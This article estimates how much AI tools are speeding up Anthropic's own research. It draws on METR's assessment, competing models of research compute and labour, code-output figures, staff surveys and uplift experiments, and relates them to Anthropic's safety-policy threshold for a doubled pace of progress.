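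Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They relied partly on non-public information, which Anthropic had the right to redact. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

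The hidden material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be the easiest figures to compare with the historical trend. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### From an acceleration to a share

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Combining that guess with the 1.9 gives AI's share of all current progress on the index. This calculation is not METR's own, and it applies to one company. If progress is r times as fast as before and AI causes a fraction a of the increase, then

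AI's share = a × (r − 1) / r

Attributing 80 percent of the 0.9 increase to AI gives 0.72, which is 38 percent of the current pace of 1.9. If AI causes only half of the increase, its share is 24 percent.

| Acceleration | Basis | Share if AI causes 80% | Share if AI causes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | METR's lowest estimate | 7% | 5% |
| 1.4× | All developers' models included | 23% | 14% |
| 1.9× | METR's main estimate | 38% | 24% |
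| 2.9× | METR's highest estimate | 52% | 33% |

The 1.9 figure is an average since October 2025, whereas the 80 percent figure applies to October 2026. METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, so AI's share for the whole year is probably below 38 percent. On the other hand, Anthropic's staff already had AI coding tools during part of the earlier period, so the old rate includes some progress due to AI that is counted as human progress in the formula.

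The index also rises when Anthropic trains larger models, so 38 percent is AI's share of all progress in capability, not of algorithmic progress alone. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The extra 0.9 must then have come from elsewhere, mostly from better algorithms, data and training methods. If these improvements supplied half of the old rate, or 0.5, they would now supply 1.4, and AI's 0.72 would be 51 percent of that. If they supplied two-thirds of the old rate, AI's share would be 46 percent.

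An extra 0.72 means that AI gives Anthropic nearly nine more months of progress a year at the old pace. Google's scheduling rule and Gemini kernel together equal about six days of progress. The comparison is loose because the companies and measures differ, but the gap is so wide that AI's help to researchers would be the larger contribution even at the low end of METR's range.

### How much of the acceleration is extra computing power

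Growth in research compute could matter as well as growth in training compute. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain that companies also use computing power to run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. This computing power determines how many ideas a company can test.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's attribution overlooks it. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

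software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a company has good reason to increase its research compute K times too, because otherwise the extra ideas would have to wait to be tested. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 percent of the increase and compute 45 percent. Splitting METR's 80 percent in this way attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI, 36 percent to extra research compute and 20 percent to other causes. AI's share of all current progress would then be 21 percent instead of 38 percent.

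The argument assumes that Anthropic could expand research compute without paying more for each additional unit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli thinks this assumption is probably false. If the marginal cost rises steeply, the company adds less compute and AI's share of the credit is larger. But he calculates that this share would reach 80 percent only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute.

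Public spending data can't settle whether growth in research compute explains the acceleration. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That includes the cost of serving customers. Steady growth in compute also can't explain an acceleration, since compute was already growing during the old trend, so Tadepalli's argument requires research compute to have grown faster after October 2025 than before.

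METR doesn't appear to have replied. According to Barlark, Tadepalli himself suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra compute because the compute became useful only once AI could write the experiments. This is the best defence of METR's figure. Crediting AI in this way fits the definition of AI-attributable progress if Anthropic would not otherwise have bought or reassigned the chips.

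Even if Anthropic would have had the chips anyway, a 55 percent share of the credit is too low for AI. Suppose AI doubles labour while research compute also doubles, so that progress doubles. The extra compute alone would have raised progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, so 63 percent of the increase depends on AI. By the same reasoning, 54 percent depends on the extra compute. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because each input makes the other more valuable. Applying the 63 percent to METR's 80 percent attributes about half of the acceleration to AI, which is the 24 percent case in the table. The range of 24 to 38 percent therefore covers most of this disagreement, but not the uncertainty in the 1.9.

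### Why doubled progress needs much faster researchers

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a factor of about ten. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps:

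1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to more than double for the total to double. She puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
2. Algorithmic progress depends on experiments as well as on labour. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to increase by the square of the factor, which gives 4 to 9.
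3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work. Holding the new pace after several months takes more help than reaching it did, which brings her to about 10.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and the middle step is particularly sensitive to its assumptions. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour instead of one half, a factor of 2 to 3 requires labour to speed up by a factor of 3.5 to 7.4. If Tadepalli is right that research compute rose in step with labour, both need to rise only 2- to 3-fold. The estimate of how much AI speeds up each researcher is therefore high only if the extra compute contributed little.

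A tenfold speedup of this kind is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, because a larger staff has to coordinate and some of its work has to wait for other work to finish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speedup as one where Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in every hour. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing a speedup that large.

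### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, also of METR, approached the question using Anthropic's records of its own code. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. If code output rises by a factor M and coding took up a fraction β of the time, research output in the simplest economic model rises by

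U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's calculations give similar overall gains whether extra code is a good or poor replacement for other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. If it is a poor replacement, researchers shift their time to other work, so an eightfold rise in code is possible only if AI has made coding enormously faster. If it is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest speedup produces the same amount of code.

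| How well code replaces other work | Coding speedup needed | Time now spent coding | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately (the simple formula) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Very well | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The range falls to about 2.3 to 2.7 after allowing for AI helping more with routine code than with critical code. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

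The biggest doubt is about the eightfold figure. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. With Kwa's middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase in code would be about 4.4-fold, and the overall speedup would be close to 2. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks. And testing more ideas may not produce more good ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Kwa's note describes testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

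AI may also help with work other than coding, which Kwa's model leaves out. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

With Greenblatt's exponents, a 2.8-fold labour speedup makes software progress 1.77 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all capability growth, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, well below METR's 1.9. Both estimates could be right, because Kwa's figures describe the spring and METR's assessment ran until the end of October, when Anthropic's staff had better models.

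### Asking people how much AI helps them

Researchers' own estimates are higher. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce around four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, staff put the speedup from the best internal model at about 12 times on average. That is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had also found the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report nearly useless for judging risk, because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

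People may overestimate how much AI adds because they judge how much faster they work, not how much more value they produce. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For example, someone might build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

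Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged their own speed in the past.

In an experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR (2026) then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but neither result clearly differed from zero.

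These later figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. The people who rely on AI most were also the least willing to take part.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI and the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This pilot compares two models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much either one adds over working without AI. But a gain that large between two recent models makes it easier to believe that Anthropic's researchers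 sped up considerably during 2026. However, the task is one of the most favourable for AI, because a program can time every attempt.

### Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling in the rate of progress is a warning sign. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. If AI caused the whole doubling, it would account for half of the progress made at the faster rate.

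Anthropic's public statements moved towards this threshold over 2026. In April it described the acceleration as well short of a doubling. In August it said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of the August document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

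In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reads METR's later assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

How close the acceleration comes to the threshold depends on how strictly the policy requires AI to be the cause. The total acceleration, 1.9-fold, is close. But if AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would still be 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.6, which is further from the threshold.

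In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. It has not said that its current models have already doubled the pace.
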